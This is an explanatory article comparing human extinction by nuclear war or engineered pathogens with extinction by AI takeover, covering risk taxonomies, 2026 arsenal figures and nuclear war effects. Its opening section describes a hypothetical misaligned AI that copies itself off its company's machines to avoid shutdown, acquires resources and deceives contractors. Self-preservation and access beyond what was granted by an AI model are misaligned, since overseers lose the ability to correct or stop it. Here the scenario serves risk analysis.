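# Human extinction by humanity's own weapons, compared with extinction by machine takeover

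## The two scenarios and the terms they need

Human extinction is the death of every human being. Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists and philosophers have discussed two ways in which humanity's own inventions could cause it. In self-destruction by weapons, people build nuclear bombs, engineered pathogens or something comparable, and detonate or release them, deliberately or by mistake. In machine takeover, artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain lasting control over the world against human wishes, and extinction follows if those systems then act in ways that nobody survives. Specialists often list the two scenarios together, but they differ in who makes the decisions that lead to extinction, which affects how likely each looks and what people could do about it.

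### A war and a takeover

Suppose a border war in eastern Europe draws in the United States and Russia. A Russian early-warning officer mistakenly reports incoming missiles, and the Russian president, who has a few minutes to decide, orders a launch. The United States fires back. Within a day, more than a thousand warheads have exploded, many of them on or near cities, and several hundred million people are dead. Soot from the burning cities reaches the upper atmosphere and blocks sunlight, an effect known as nuclear winter, and harvests fail for years. Countries that no missile hit run out of grain, then of fuel and medicine, and their governments collapse. Humanity goes extinct only if hunger, disease and fighting also kill all the remaining groups over the following decades, including the fishing villages of Patagonia and the sheep farmers of New Zealand. Scientists dispute whether this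 last stage is possible. People made every decision along the way, from the design of the warheads to the order to fire.

Now suppose no war takes place. A large company has handed most of its research, purchasing and computer centre operations to an AI system far more capable than its staff. Training has left the system with an objective slightly different from the one its developers intended. It will do better on that objective if nobody can switch it off, so it copies itself to machines outside the company, earns money, hires contractors who do not know whom they are working for, and gains access to power grids and automated factories. By the time governments try to shut it down, they cannot. People made the early decisions, but the system makes the ones that lead to extinction. It either kills people because they might still interfere, or covers farmland with power stations and computing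 halls until the land no longer feeds anyone.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI system need not be conscious or hostile to behave dangerously, since extra resources and continued operation can help it towards an objective that has nothing to do with harming people. They add that not every capable system would seek power, and that many takeover scenarios depend on capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated.

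Sienicki and Sienicki also set a standard of proof that is useful for both scenarios. An argument for extinction has to explain the initial failure, how it spreads, and why people fail to stop it. It must also explain why nobody survives or recovers, even though human populations live far apart, in different circumstances, and can adapt. Evidence for one step does not establish the next. They wrote this about AI, but it applies at least as well to war. Evidence that a thousand cities would burn would establish an enormous death toll, but it would not show that everyone in a place as remote as Patagonia would die.

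### Terms

Arguments about nuclear war in particular become confused when one side means extinction and the other means billions of deaths, so the terms need defining first.

Literal extinction is awkward to ask about in a survey. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large 2022 forecasting study, counted humanity as extinct if its population fell below 5,000, so the study's figures include some futures in which a few thousand people are still alive.

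A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity. The organisers of the same tournament set the threshold at more than 10% within five years, which today means more than 800 million people. The influenza of 1918 does not meet it, having killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. The epidemics that followed the European arrival in the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population, but they do not meet it either, because the deaths were spread over more than a century.

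Collapse is a worldwide breakdown of states, trade and industry that some people survive. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term prospects. Because the loss must be permanent, even a terrible disaster is not an existential catastrophe if people recover from it after five hundred years.

By definition, then, extinction is always an existential catastrophe, but the other terms can apply separately. A war and famine that killed five billion of the world's eight billion people would pass the threshold for a global catastrophe several times over, yet leave three billion alive, about as many as in 1960. Mass death also doesn't have to cause collapse. England lost between a third and a half of its people to the plague of 1348–49 but kept its king and law courts and continued its war with France. Even after a collapse, humanity could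 recover without rebuilding the present world. Sienicki and Sienicki judge recovery by whether enough capacity for a viable human future survives, whatever institutions or technologies it rests on.

Machine takeover need not cause extinction, but it is the term most easily confused with it, because the best-known takeover stories end that way. AI systems could control the armies, the banks and the power stations, keep everyone fed and healthy, and never give control back. Sienicki and Sienicki call this permanent human disempowerment and note that people could survive and even prosper under it. It would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. If people regained control after fifty years, the takeover would not have been an existential catastrophe. A permanent worldwide dictatorship run by humans would also be an existential catastrophe, though not a machine takeover.

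Two cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The first is a pathogen that makes everyone infertile. It might kill nobody directly, and humans would survive for another century or so. Whether the species counts as extinct from the moment of infection depends on whether medicine could restore fertility in that time. The second is gradual delegation, in which voters, companies and officials hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems decide better. This is consistent with human wishes at first. It becomes a takeover when people want the authority back and have no realistic way to recover it, though there may be no particular day on which they lost control.

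### The idea that humanity could end itself

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat well outside the danger zone. The test was the immediate background to the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which the philosopher Bertrand Russell read to the press in London on 9 July 1955. Albert Einstein had signed it days before his death, and nine other scientists also signed. The manifesto warned that radioactive dust from a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race, but it did not claim to know how far the dust would travel. The idea of machine takeover is about as old. The British mathematician Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that one should expect machines to take control at some stage, though for decades few people treated this as a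 practical matter.

Jonathan Schell, a writer at *The New Yorker*, gave the nuclear argument its fullest popular form in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982). By then fallout had become a less convincing way for everyone to die, and Schell relied heavily on damage to the ozone layer, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. He conceded that nobody could prove that a nuclear war would cause extinction. But he argued that because everything was at stake and the planet was so poorly understood, people had no right to gamble and should treat the possibility as they would a certainty. A year later the first studies of nuclear winter appeared, and soot replaced ozone loss as the leading mechanism. A sceptic may find it suspicious that the conclusion survived while the reasons for it changed twice. Schell's book already offers a reply to this, since it argues that scientists had stumbled on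 the ozone effect decades after the first bombs and that it would be rash to assume there were no more surprises.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put weapons and machines into one framework in *Existential Risks* (2002), the paper from which much of the present field grew. He defined existential risks by their outcome, either the end of intelligent life originating on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. This let him put nuclear war, engineered pathogens and a badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) on the same list. He excluded a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan because he judged that humanity would recover from it. He also made the lasting point that people can't learn to handle these risks by trial and error, as they usually do with dangers, because nobody would be left to learn from the first error.

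In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement is short enough that people who disagree about a lot could sign it. "Extinction from AI" covers a machine takeover, but also self-destruction by weapons, such as a pathogen that a person designs using AI. The signatories also ranked nuclear war as a comparable priority without committing to the view that it could kill everyone.

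### Nuclear arsenals in 2026

Only the nuclear danger involves hardware that analysts can count. Kristensen and Korda (2026) estimate in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), that nine states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. In the table, deployed warheads are those on missiles or at bases with operational forces. The military stockpile also includes warheads in storage that could enter service after some preparation, and the total also includes retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

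| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads are on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. These are the warheads a country could launch within minutes of a false alarm.

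The world has about a sixth as many nuclear warheads as it did at the Cold War peak. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts that peak at roughly 70,300 in 1986 and places most of the reduction in the 1990s. The total still falls a little each year, by 54 in the latest count, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired. The number available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, the ninth annual increase in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). China is expanding its arsenal fastest, and in March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in France's. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecasts that the world total will probably start to rise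 too in the coming years.

All these figures are estimates, and they are getting harder to make. Much of the increase in the estimated Russian stockpile since 2025 comes from Kristensen and Korda's reassessment of the evidence. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, who has access to intelligence reports, told Congress he put the stockpile at about 4,600, some 200 above their estimate. France has stopped publishing the size of its arsenal, as Britain did in 2021.

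One good source of data disappeared when New START expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The 2010 treaty limited Russia and the United States to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers each, and provided for inspections to verify compliance. Its expiry left the two largest arsenals without any caps for the first time in more than half a century, as the Associated Press noted in *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to the numerical limits for a time. According to Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!*, the United States was not interested in restraining its own forces while China built up, and wants any new agreement to include China.

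Some restraint may have outlasted the treaty. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast episode recorded that week, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. That period ended in August, and Kommersant describes the two powers as having no tacit understandings left, let alone treaties. The remaining agreements are older ones, including one from 1971, that reduce the danger of misreading the other side's actions but do not limit weapons. The wider treaty system is also in poor condition. In May 2026, the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states have renounced nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

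On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen. In a joint declaration, which Xinhua published as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), they repeated Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's formula that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They set no deadline or format for the talks and did not commit to a treaty, as Gulf News reported in *'No winners in nuclear war'*. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* lists some modest steps that could follow. The three governments could warn one another before missile tests, as Russia already does with each of the other two, and China could open a round-the-clock crisis centre like those in Washington and Moscow. More ambitiously, all three could voluntarily promise, without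 formal verification, to stay under New START's old ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. This would require little of Beijing, because China would probably remain below that number even with a missile in every launcher it has.

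## How risk analysts separate weapons from machines

Analysts sort the possible causes of extinction largely to group together dangers that call for the same kind of work. A cap on deployed missiles, for example, would limit the damage from a war between Russia and the United States, but it would do nothing about an AI system that had copied itself out of a company's data centre. Analysts disagree about whether to sort by what humanity would lose, where the danger comes from, how the harm spreads, or who wants it to happen. As a result, nuclear war and machine takeover are side by side in some schemes and far apart in others.

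### Sorting by what humanity loses

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts dangers into four classes by their outcome. In a "bang", intelligent life from Earth dies out in a fairly sudden disaster, either accidental or deliberate. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops much further. A "shriek" is an advanced future that achieves only a narrow band of what would have been desirable, and a "whimper" is an advanced civilisation that gradually loses whatever made it valuable. Bostrom ordered his list of bangs by a rough guess at their probability, as a basis for discussion, and placed nuclear war second and badly programmed superintelligence fourth. His example of such a superintelligence is a machine that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device and kills the person who asked.

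Both dangers also appear in other classes. A nuclear war with survivors is a crunch if civilisation never recovers. A takeover by a superintelligence that pursues faulty goals is a shriek if some form of advanced life survives. A world run by a small group of people who chose the first superintelligence's goals may also be a shriek. The classes still serve Bostrom's purpose of showing how much humanity could lose, but they are less useful to a government deciding what to inspect.

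*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) replaced the four classes with four others, based on whether and how humanity reaches technological maturity, which is roughly the greatest possible productivity and control over nature. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a hopelessly flawed way. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity in good shape but later ruins its prospects.

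Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life originating on Earth, because he sees no reason to think that the boundary of the biological species marks what is worth caring about. If a machine killed every person and then built a rich civilisation with nobody conscious in it, the outcome would fit his category of flawed realisation better than human extinction. One of his own examples of flawed realisation is the replacement of biological minds by unconscious machines. A nuclear war that killed everyone would be extinction on any definition. Even a scheme that ignores causes can therefore separate the two dangers, because a takeover, unlike such a war, may leave a successor. Both count as extinction if the word means the death of every human being.

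### Sorting by origin, pathway and agent

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts risks by their source and when they arise. He separates natural risks, such as asteroids, from existing anthropogenic risks, such as nuclear war and climate change, and from future risks, which include engineered pandemics and AI systems whose goals conflict with human ones. The line between natural and man-made risks has a statistical basis. Humanity has survived natural hazards for about two hundred thousand years, so the chance that one of them ends it in any particular century is probably very small. Bostrom makes the same argument and adds that humanity has no comparable record of surviving recent inventions.

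Ord separates nuclear weapons from AI mainly by when the risk arises, so unaligned AI will move from a future risk to a present one once someone builds a system capable of taking over.

In *Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), Shahar Avin, Bonnie Wintle, Julius Weitzdörfer and colleagues break down each scenario by which critical system fails, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or contain it. In a nuclear winter, the atmosphere spreads the soot, farming fails, and prevention has already failed because governments could not settle a dispute without war. In a pandemic, the critical system is the human body, and travellers spread the disease. The steps that Sienicki and Sienicki require of an argument for extinction by AI have much the same structure.

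This approach is useful because scenarios with unrelated causes can overlap. An asteroid impact, a very large volcanic eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way of producing food without much sun would help after any of them. The approach works less well for machine takeover, because an AI system that can plan may target whichever critical system people have left undefended, while soot and viruses each spread in a characteristic way.

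Émile Torres, in *Agential Risks* (2016), complained that writers on existential risk had catalogued dangerous tools and neglected whoever might use them. Torres treats such a risk as a tool paired with an agent who could cause a catastrophe through "error or terror". Torres's list of agents with a possible motive includes apocalyptic believers, some extreme environmentalists and a superintelligent machine. Unlike a warhead, which is always a tool, an AI system may be a tool at one stage of its development and an agent at a later one.

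Because people can also use AI as a weapon, "AI risk" itself needs to be subdivided. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe's *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019) divides it into misuse, accident and structure. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) summarises these categories. Misuse is deliberate harmful use. An accident happens when a fault or oversight makes a system behave in an unexpected and harmful way. A structural risk arises when a system "shapes the broader environment in ways that could be disruptive or harmful".

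Machine takeover mostly counts as an accident, even though the system outwits its makers. A person who gets an AI system to design a pathogen is misusing it. A risk is structural if, for example, software lets two nuclear powers find each other's submarines. The software works as intended and nobody misuses it, but each government now fears losing its ability to retaliate and has more reason to fire first in a crisis.

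### State risks and transition risks

Dangers also differ in how they add up over time. The usual terms for this difference go back to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). The encyclopaedia entry *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, defines a state risk as one that comes with being in a certain condition, and a step risk, or transition risk, as one that comes with moving to a new condition. Large nuclear arsenals create a state risk because each year that thousands of warheads are ready to fire brings some chance of a war.

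If the chance of extinction is p every year, humanity survives one year with probability 1 − p and n years with probability (1 − p)^n. The table gives the probability of survival for three illustrative values of p.

| Yearly risk p | Survival over 10 years | Over 100 years | Over 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1% | 90.4% | 36.6% | 0.004% |

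In this formula, p is the yearly chance of extinction, not of nuclear war, which might leave survivors. If nuclear war has a 1% chance each year and one such war in a hundred would kill everyone, p is 0.01%. Humanity then has a 99% chance of surviving the century, but only a 37% chance of avoiding nuclear war in that time.

With a state risk, early action is worth more than late action. Suppose the annual risk of extinction is 0.1% and governments can halve it permanently. Doing so now raises the chance of surviving a century from 90.5% to 95.1%, while waiting fifty years raises it only to 92.8%.

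Real yearly risks vary. Ord has written that Russia's invasion of Ukraine brought the nuclear powers substantially closer to war, though not as close as in the Cuban missile crisis. The chance of surviving a whole period is the product of the survival chances for each year, and a single crisis can add more risk than decades of calm. Forty-nine years at 0.05% and one year at 5% give a total risk of about 7.3%, most of it from the year at 5%.

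Unlike a state risk, a transition risk is one that humanity faces once, with some probability q of extinction, and then it is over. The first atomic test, in July 1945, is an example. Bostrom calls it the first man-made existential risk, because there was some concern at the time that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but a danger that people cannot yet rule out still counts as a risk when they have to decide. The test ended that worry, but the arsenals that followed brought a state risk, so nuclear weapons have presented both kinds.

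The EA Forum entry describes AI as perhaps the clearest case of a transition risk, because the danger comes when people first build systems able to overpower them. If those systems are safe, they could help guard against later threats, including badly designed rival systems. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares the decision to launch superintelligence to heart surgery. Without the operation, the patient runs a small daily risk that accumulates, while the operation carries a much larger risk, but only once.

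The surgical comparison assumes a single operation. Bostrom acknowledges that superintelligence may have no launch date and may arrive through many gradual deployments, though he expects the basic trade-off to carry over. Whether it does depends on whether one safe system reduces the danger from later ones. Suppose developers release twenty generations of increasingly capable systems, each with a 1% chance of a fatal takeover, and a safe generation gives no protection against the next. The chance of surviving all twenty is 0.99^20, or about 82%, which is the state-risk formula with generations in place of years. Bostrom also cites a 2024 model by Jones in which AI carries a constant yearly risk of extinction for as long as people run it. AI therefore fits the transition type well if the first safe system ends the danger, and badly if many developers keep releasing stronger systems that could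 each fail.

Delay also affects the two kinds of risk differently, since it adds to a state risk but may reduce a transition risk if people use the time to prepare. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, wants to put off superintelligence until 2040 so that the world is ready for it. But the weapons would remain in place during those fourteen years. If the background extinction risk were 0.1% a year, the delay would lower the chance of survival by about 1.4 percentage points, and it would be justified only if it reduced the risk from AI by more than that.

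Bostrom summarises a 2021 model by Binder of when to stop waiting and launch the machine. People should keep waiting as long as another year improves the odds of a safe launch by a larger proportion than the background risk takes away. More dangerous weapons raise the background risk, so they strengthen the case for launching sooner. Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth of its current value each year, a safe launch ends the background risk, and a failed one kills everyone. With a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best wait is about 29 years, by which time the launch risk is just under 1%. With a background risk of 1% a year, the best wait is about eight years, and people should accept a launch risk of nearly 9%.

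The answer depends heavily on which deaths count as background risk. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before AI to be low compared with the risk of the transition to AI, according to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion guide to the book. In the 2026 paper, he counts the years of life of people now alive, so the harm of waiting includes deaths from ageing and disease, which kill most of the 170,000 people who die each day. He then finds that launching superintelligence immediately would raise average life expectancy if the risk of everyone dying were below 97%, because a person with 40 years left would exchange them for a chance of 1,400. The calculation leaves out everyone not yet born, who would also lose their lives through extinction, so it does not show how much extinction risk humanity should accept.

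### Aim, execution and means

Much of the disagreement among these schemes disappears if one asks three separate questions about any catastrophe: who forms the aim, who carries it out, and what does the killing. The table applies these questions to five cases, assuming each disaster kills everyone.

| Case | Who forms the aim | Who carries it out | What does the killing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate first strike | A government | Officers and missile crews | Nuclear explosions and their after-effects |
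| War on a false warning | A government that believes it is retaliating | Officers and missile crews | The same |
| Automatic retaliation | Leaders, in advance | Sensors and radio equipment, perhaps with a small crew | The same |
| Laboratory escape | Nobody | Nobody; a worker or a filter fails | A pathogen |
| Machine that uses human-built bombs | The machine | The machine, perhaps through people it deceives | Nuclear explosions and their after-effects |

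A deliberate first strike is easy to classify because people both intend the attack and carry it out. The aim in the table is the purpose of the act, which may not be extinction, since hardly any government that orders an attack wants humanity to end.

A false warning of missile attack occurred shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet satellite system reported an American missile launch, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at an early-warning centre near Moscow, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that a real first strike would hardly consist of five missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds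 as missile exhaust. People often exaggerate how close this came to war. Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might also have doubted the warning.

If a war had followed, a machine's mistake would have been one of its causes, but the war would still have been self-destruction by weapons. The satellite data was false, but Soviet leaders would have chosen the aim and given the order. Torres would call this an error by a human agent. If a modern warning system that used AI made the same mistake and a war followed, the war would count as an AI accident under Zwetsloot and Dafoe's headings. That would place it under the same heading as a machine takeover, even though the warning system would have had no goal that a war could serve.

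Bostrom points out that keeping large arsenals on hair-trigger alert inevitably carries a significant risk of accidental war, so such a war would be partly the result of a choice. A state may even make its control systems risky on purpose, because an opponent has more to fear from a threat that nobody fully controls.

The Soviet Union built a nearly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, to strike back after an attack had killed the leadership. David Hoffman describes the system, which entered service in 1985, in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Leaders could activate it in a crisis, and it would then monitor for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and loss of contact with the high command. If it detected both, a few officers in a deep bunker could fire command rockets, which would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving missiles. Soviet planners considered but rejected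 a version with no officers in the bunker. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still in service.

Perimeter with a crew is an unusual way of carrying out a human order. The crewless version is harder to classify. If its sensors had mistaken an earthquake for an attack while a technical fault cut off the high command, it would have started a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Even so, people would have chosen its purpose years before, and it would have had no function beyond launching the missiles. It would also have controlled a single decision for a few minutes, which is too brief to count as a takeover. A serious argument in Perimeter's favour was that leaders who know retaliation is certain can wait when a warning looks doubtful, as one would want them to on a night like 26 September 1983.

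A laboratory escape doesn't fit neatly under any of the headings, because it can kill people without anyone intending to. Bostrom mentions Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and produced a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. If a comparable human virus escaped and killed everyone, it would count as self-destruction by weapons only if "weapon" included any engineered pathogen, whatever its makers intended. The escape fits easily into Torres's category of error. The lack of intent matters less to Avin and colleagues, since an escaped virus spreads in the same way as a stolen one and calls for the same vaccines.

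The schemes differ most clearly on the last row of the table, where a machine uses human-built bombs. An analyst who classifies by what does the killing will group this case with ordinary nuclear war. It falls under AI in Ord's and Torres's schemes. In Bostrom's 2002 scheme it is a "bang" whether it is grouped with weapons or with AI, and in his 2013 scheme its category depends on whether the machine survives the war and builds anything afterwards.

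The best way to tell self-destruction from takeover is by who forms the aim. People who start a war can change their minds, lose their nerve or die in it, and governments can negotiate with them beforehand. A machine with its own aim might treat the war as one step in a longer plan and respond to whatever survivors did next. The means of killing matters more for working out who could survive the first few years. As long as no one comes looking for it, a food store is equally useful in a nuclear winter whoever started the war.

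### Causes that both dangers share

Classifying risks by cause can hide what the causes have in common. Ord raised this objection in an interview with Andy Fitch for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* blog. He said researchers divide existential risk into silos and tend to regard people who work on broader problems as doing something else. His main example was war between great powers, which the field calls a risk factor. Such a war was the background to the development of the atomic bomb, and friction between the powers then drove the Cold War nuclear build-up. He thought that ruling out a great-power war over the coming century would remove perhaps a tenth of all existential risk.

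Rivalry between states can also make machine takeover more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that a belief in an AI arms race could discourage safety precautions, make international cooperation harder, increase investment in autonomous weapons and raise the chance of armed conflict. Suppose a company skips six months of testing because its government fears that a foreign competitor will get ahead, and the system it releases takes over. Most schemes would record this as a failure of AI alignment and omit the rivalry that led to it.

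The omission can distort funding decisions. Suppose the coming century has a 50% chance of being hostile and is otherwise calm, and that self-destruction and takeover each have a 10% chance in a hostile century and a 2% chance in a calm one. Each danger then has a 6% chance overall. If diplomacy cuts the chance of a hostile century from 50% to 25%, both figures fall to 4%. A funder who counted only the reduction in nuclear risk, or only the reduction in AI risk, would miss half the benefit.

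The objection is a sound reason to record shared causes alongside the separate dangers, but those dangers still need their own work. By Ord's own estimate, ruling out great-power war would leave about nine-tenths of the total risk. Countries on good terms could still build an AI system that none of them could control.

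## Whether a nuclear war could kill everyone

To cause human extinction, a nuclear war would have to kill people who live thousands of kilometres from any target. With about 8.2 billion people alive today, even the 2022 forecasting tournament's looser threshold of 5,000 people means that no more than one person in 1.6 million could survive. Nuclear weapons kill directly, by blast, heat and fallout, and indirectly, by cooling the climate until crops fail. Specialists mostly agree that the direct effects would leave billions of people alive, but they have argued about the indirect effects since 1983.

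### Blast and heat

In *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the security researcher Jeffrey Ladish considers whether nuclear blasts alone could kill everyone. A one-megaton warhead knocks down most houses over an area of about 155 km², and Ladish assumes that everyone in that area dies. He takes the world's arsenal as 14,000 warheads and counts each as a full megaton, though he thinks the real average is nearer 100 kilotons. Together the blasts would cover 14,000 × 155 = 2.17 million km². He compares this with 10.2 million km² of urban land and concludes that the warheads could not destroy even all the areas where people are most concentrated.

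In this comparison, Ladish mistakes the Earth's total surface area for its land area. He gets 10.2 million km² by taking 2% of 510 million km², but land covers about 149 million km², and 2% of that is about 3 million km².

Measurements of urban land vary because map-makers define "urban" differently. A satellite-based map published in 2009 by Annemarie Schneider and colleagues shows about 660,000 km² of built-up land. A Columbia University map relies on night-time lights, and so includes many suburbs and the gaps between towns. It shows about 3.5 million km². The table repeats Ladish's calculation with the 12,187 warheads that existed in January 2026. Blast area grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a warhead with a tenth of the yield flattens about a fifth of the area.

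| Assumed yield | Area per warhead | Area for 12,187 warheads | Share of all land | Share of urban land (narrow / broad map) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megaton | 155 km² | 1.89 million km² | 1.3% | 286% / 54% |
| 100 kilotons | 33 km² | 0.41 million km² | 0.3% | 62% / 12% |

After the correction, the arsenal could cover the world's cities almost three times over on the narrow map and with Ladish's generous yield, so one can no longer say it is too small to destroy them. His conclusion still holds, but for a different reason. Over two-fifths of humanity, more than three billion people, live outside urban areas on a hundred times as much land, and no attacker could reach them all by blast, even by aiming every warhead at them. Ladish adds that nuclear states threaten only a few countries at a time, so most of Africa and South America would suffer no blast damage.

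### Fallout and the cobalt bomb

When a warhead explodes at ground level, the fireball sucks up soil, which mixes with the bomb's radioactive remains and falls back nearby as dust, called local fallout. A burst high in the air creates little local fallout. Military planners prefer air bursts for cities because these spread the blast further, and they keep ground bursts mainly for hardened targets such as missile silos.

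Ladish calculates fallout the same way as blast. A one-megaton ground burst contaminates about 8,000 km² to more than 100 rads an hour. The rad is a unit of absorbed radiation, and about 400 rads in a short time kill half the people exposed. Fourteen thousand such bursts would contaminate 112 million km². That is three-quarters of the world's land, though it comes to less than a quarter with Ladish's mistaken figure for land area. Today's arsenal would contaminate 65% of the land if every warhead yielded a megaton, and less than 7% if each yielded 100 kilotons, assuming that the area shrinks in proportion to the yield. Fallout is therefore a more plausible way to kill everyone than blast, at least by this calculation.

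Fallout would still leave survivors, partly because it decays quickly. The dose rate falls roughly with time to the power of −1.2, so it drops tenfold for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. A place that receives 100 rads an hour one hour after the explosion receives about 10 rads an hour after seven hours, 1 after two days and 0.1 after two weeks. Someone who stayed outdoors from the first hour would absorb about 340 rads in those two weeks and might well die. Someone behind enough earth to block all but a fortieth of the radiation would absorb about 9. Ladish points out that people can build such a shelter in a day or two with a shovel and some boards.

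The wind also spreads fallout very unevenly, and lethal concentrations extend for hundreds of kilometres rather than thousands. Dust that reaches the upper atmosphere can travel round the world, but it has usually lost most of its radioactivity by the time it comes down. In Nevil Shute's 1957 novel *On the Beach*, the last people alive wait in Melbourne for the fallout clouds to arrive. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, says the book reinforced public dread at a time when people feared that air currents would poison the whole planet. By the 1970s, scientists understood that fallout was limited in range and duration. A strike on a nuclear power station or a store of spent fuel would release longer-lived material, but Ladish expects it to spread no more than several hundred kilometres.

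The physicist Leo Szilard described a way round the quick decay of fallout on an American radio programme in February 1950. A bomb-maker could surround a hydrogen bomb with a material that becomes radioactive for years when it absorbs neutrons. Cobalt is suitable because it turns into cobalt-60, which has a half-life of 5.3 years. Szilard, who meant this as a warning, estimated that about 50 tons of neutrons, from some 500 tons of heavy hydrogen, would be enough to kill everyone.

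A rough check shows that this was plausible. Each neutron can make one atom of cobalt-60, which weighs about sixty times as much as the neutron, so 50 tons of neutrons could make at most 3,000 tons of cobalt-60. Spread evenly over land and sea, that is about 6 grams per square kilometre. A person living in the open would absorb about 1,700 rads in the first year, which would probably be fatal.

The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the fallout spreads evenly. Wind and rain would leave some valleys and islands with a tenth of the average dose, and most people would survive 170 rads if it took a year to accumulate. Cobalt-60 lasts a long time because it decays slowly, which also makes its radiation fairly weak from hour to hour. At about 5 rads a day, people would have time to move to a cleaner place, scrape away the topsoil or live mostly underground. Ladish adds that covering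 the Earth with such weapons would probably cost as much as the largest existing arsenals and would serve no military purpose. No country is known to have deployed them in large numbers. Russia claims to have developed a 100-megaton underwater weapon and has hinted that it could have a radiological use, but Ladish thinks Russia is unlikely to build many.

### From burning cities to failed harvests

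Soot can kill people far from any explosion by causing famine. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), which the US Congress ordered, sets out the chain of events from detonation to famine.

The heat of a nuclear explosion travels ahead of the blast and can set fire to materials several kilometres away. The blast wave blows out some of the flames, but it also starts new fires and leaves smouldering rubble. How the fires develop depends on the fuel load, meaning the weight of burnable material per square metre. Researchers have good estimates of it for forests but poor ones for modern cities, where building materials and fire standards have changed a great deal since the Second World War.

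With enough fuel and the right weather, the separate fires merge into a firestorm, a single blaze that draws in air from all sides and sends up a powerful column of hot smoke. Otherwise the wind drives an ordinary line of fire across the city, and the smoke stays lower. A firestorm formed in Hiroshima but not in Nagasaki, a hilly city that the United States bombed with a more powerful weapon.

How long smoke stays in the atmosphere depends largely on its height. In the troposphere, the lowest layer, rain and other processes remove it in days or weeks. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 km up, there is hardly any rain and little vertical mixing, so smoke can stay for years. Black soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which makes it rise further. Scientists saw this happen with smoke from the forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20, and some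 of that smoke stayed in the stratosphere for many months. Those fires put at most 0.02 teragrams (Tg) of soot there, where one teragram is a million tonnes.

Large amounts of soot in the stratosphere would cool the land within weeks and the oceans more slowly. Less water would evaporate, so less rain would fall. Crops would fail from frost, drought, weak light, or a growing season too short for them to ripen.

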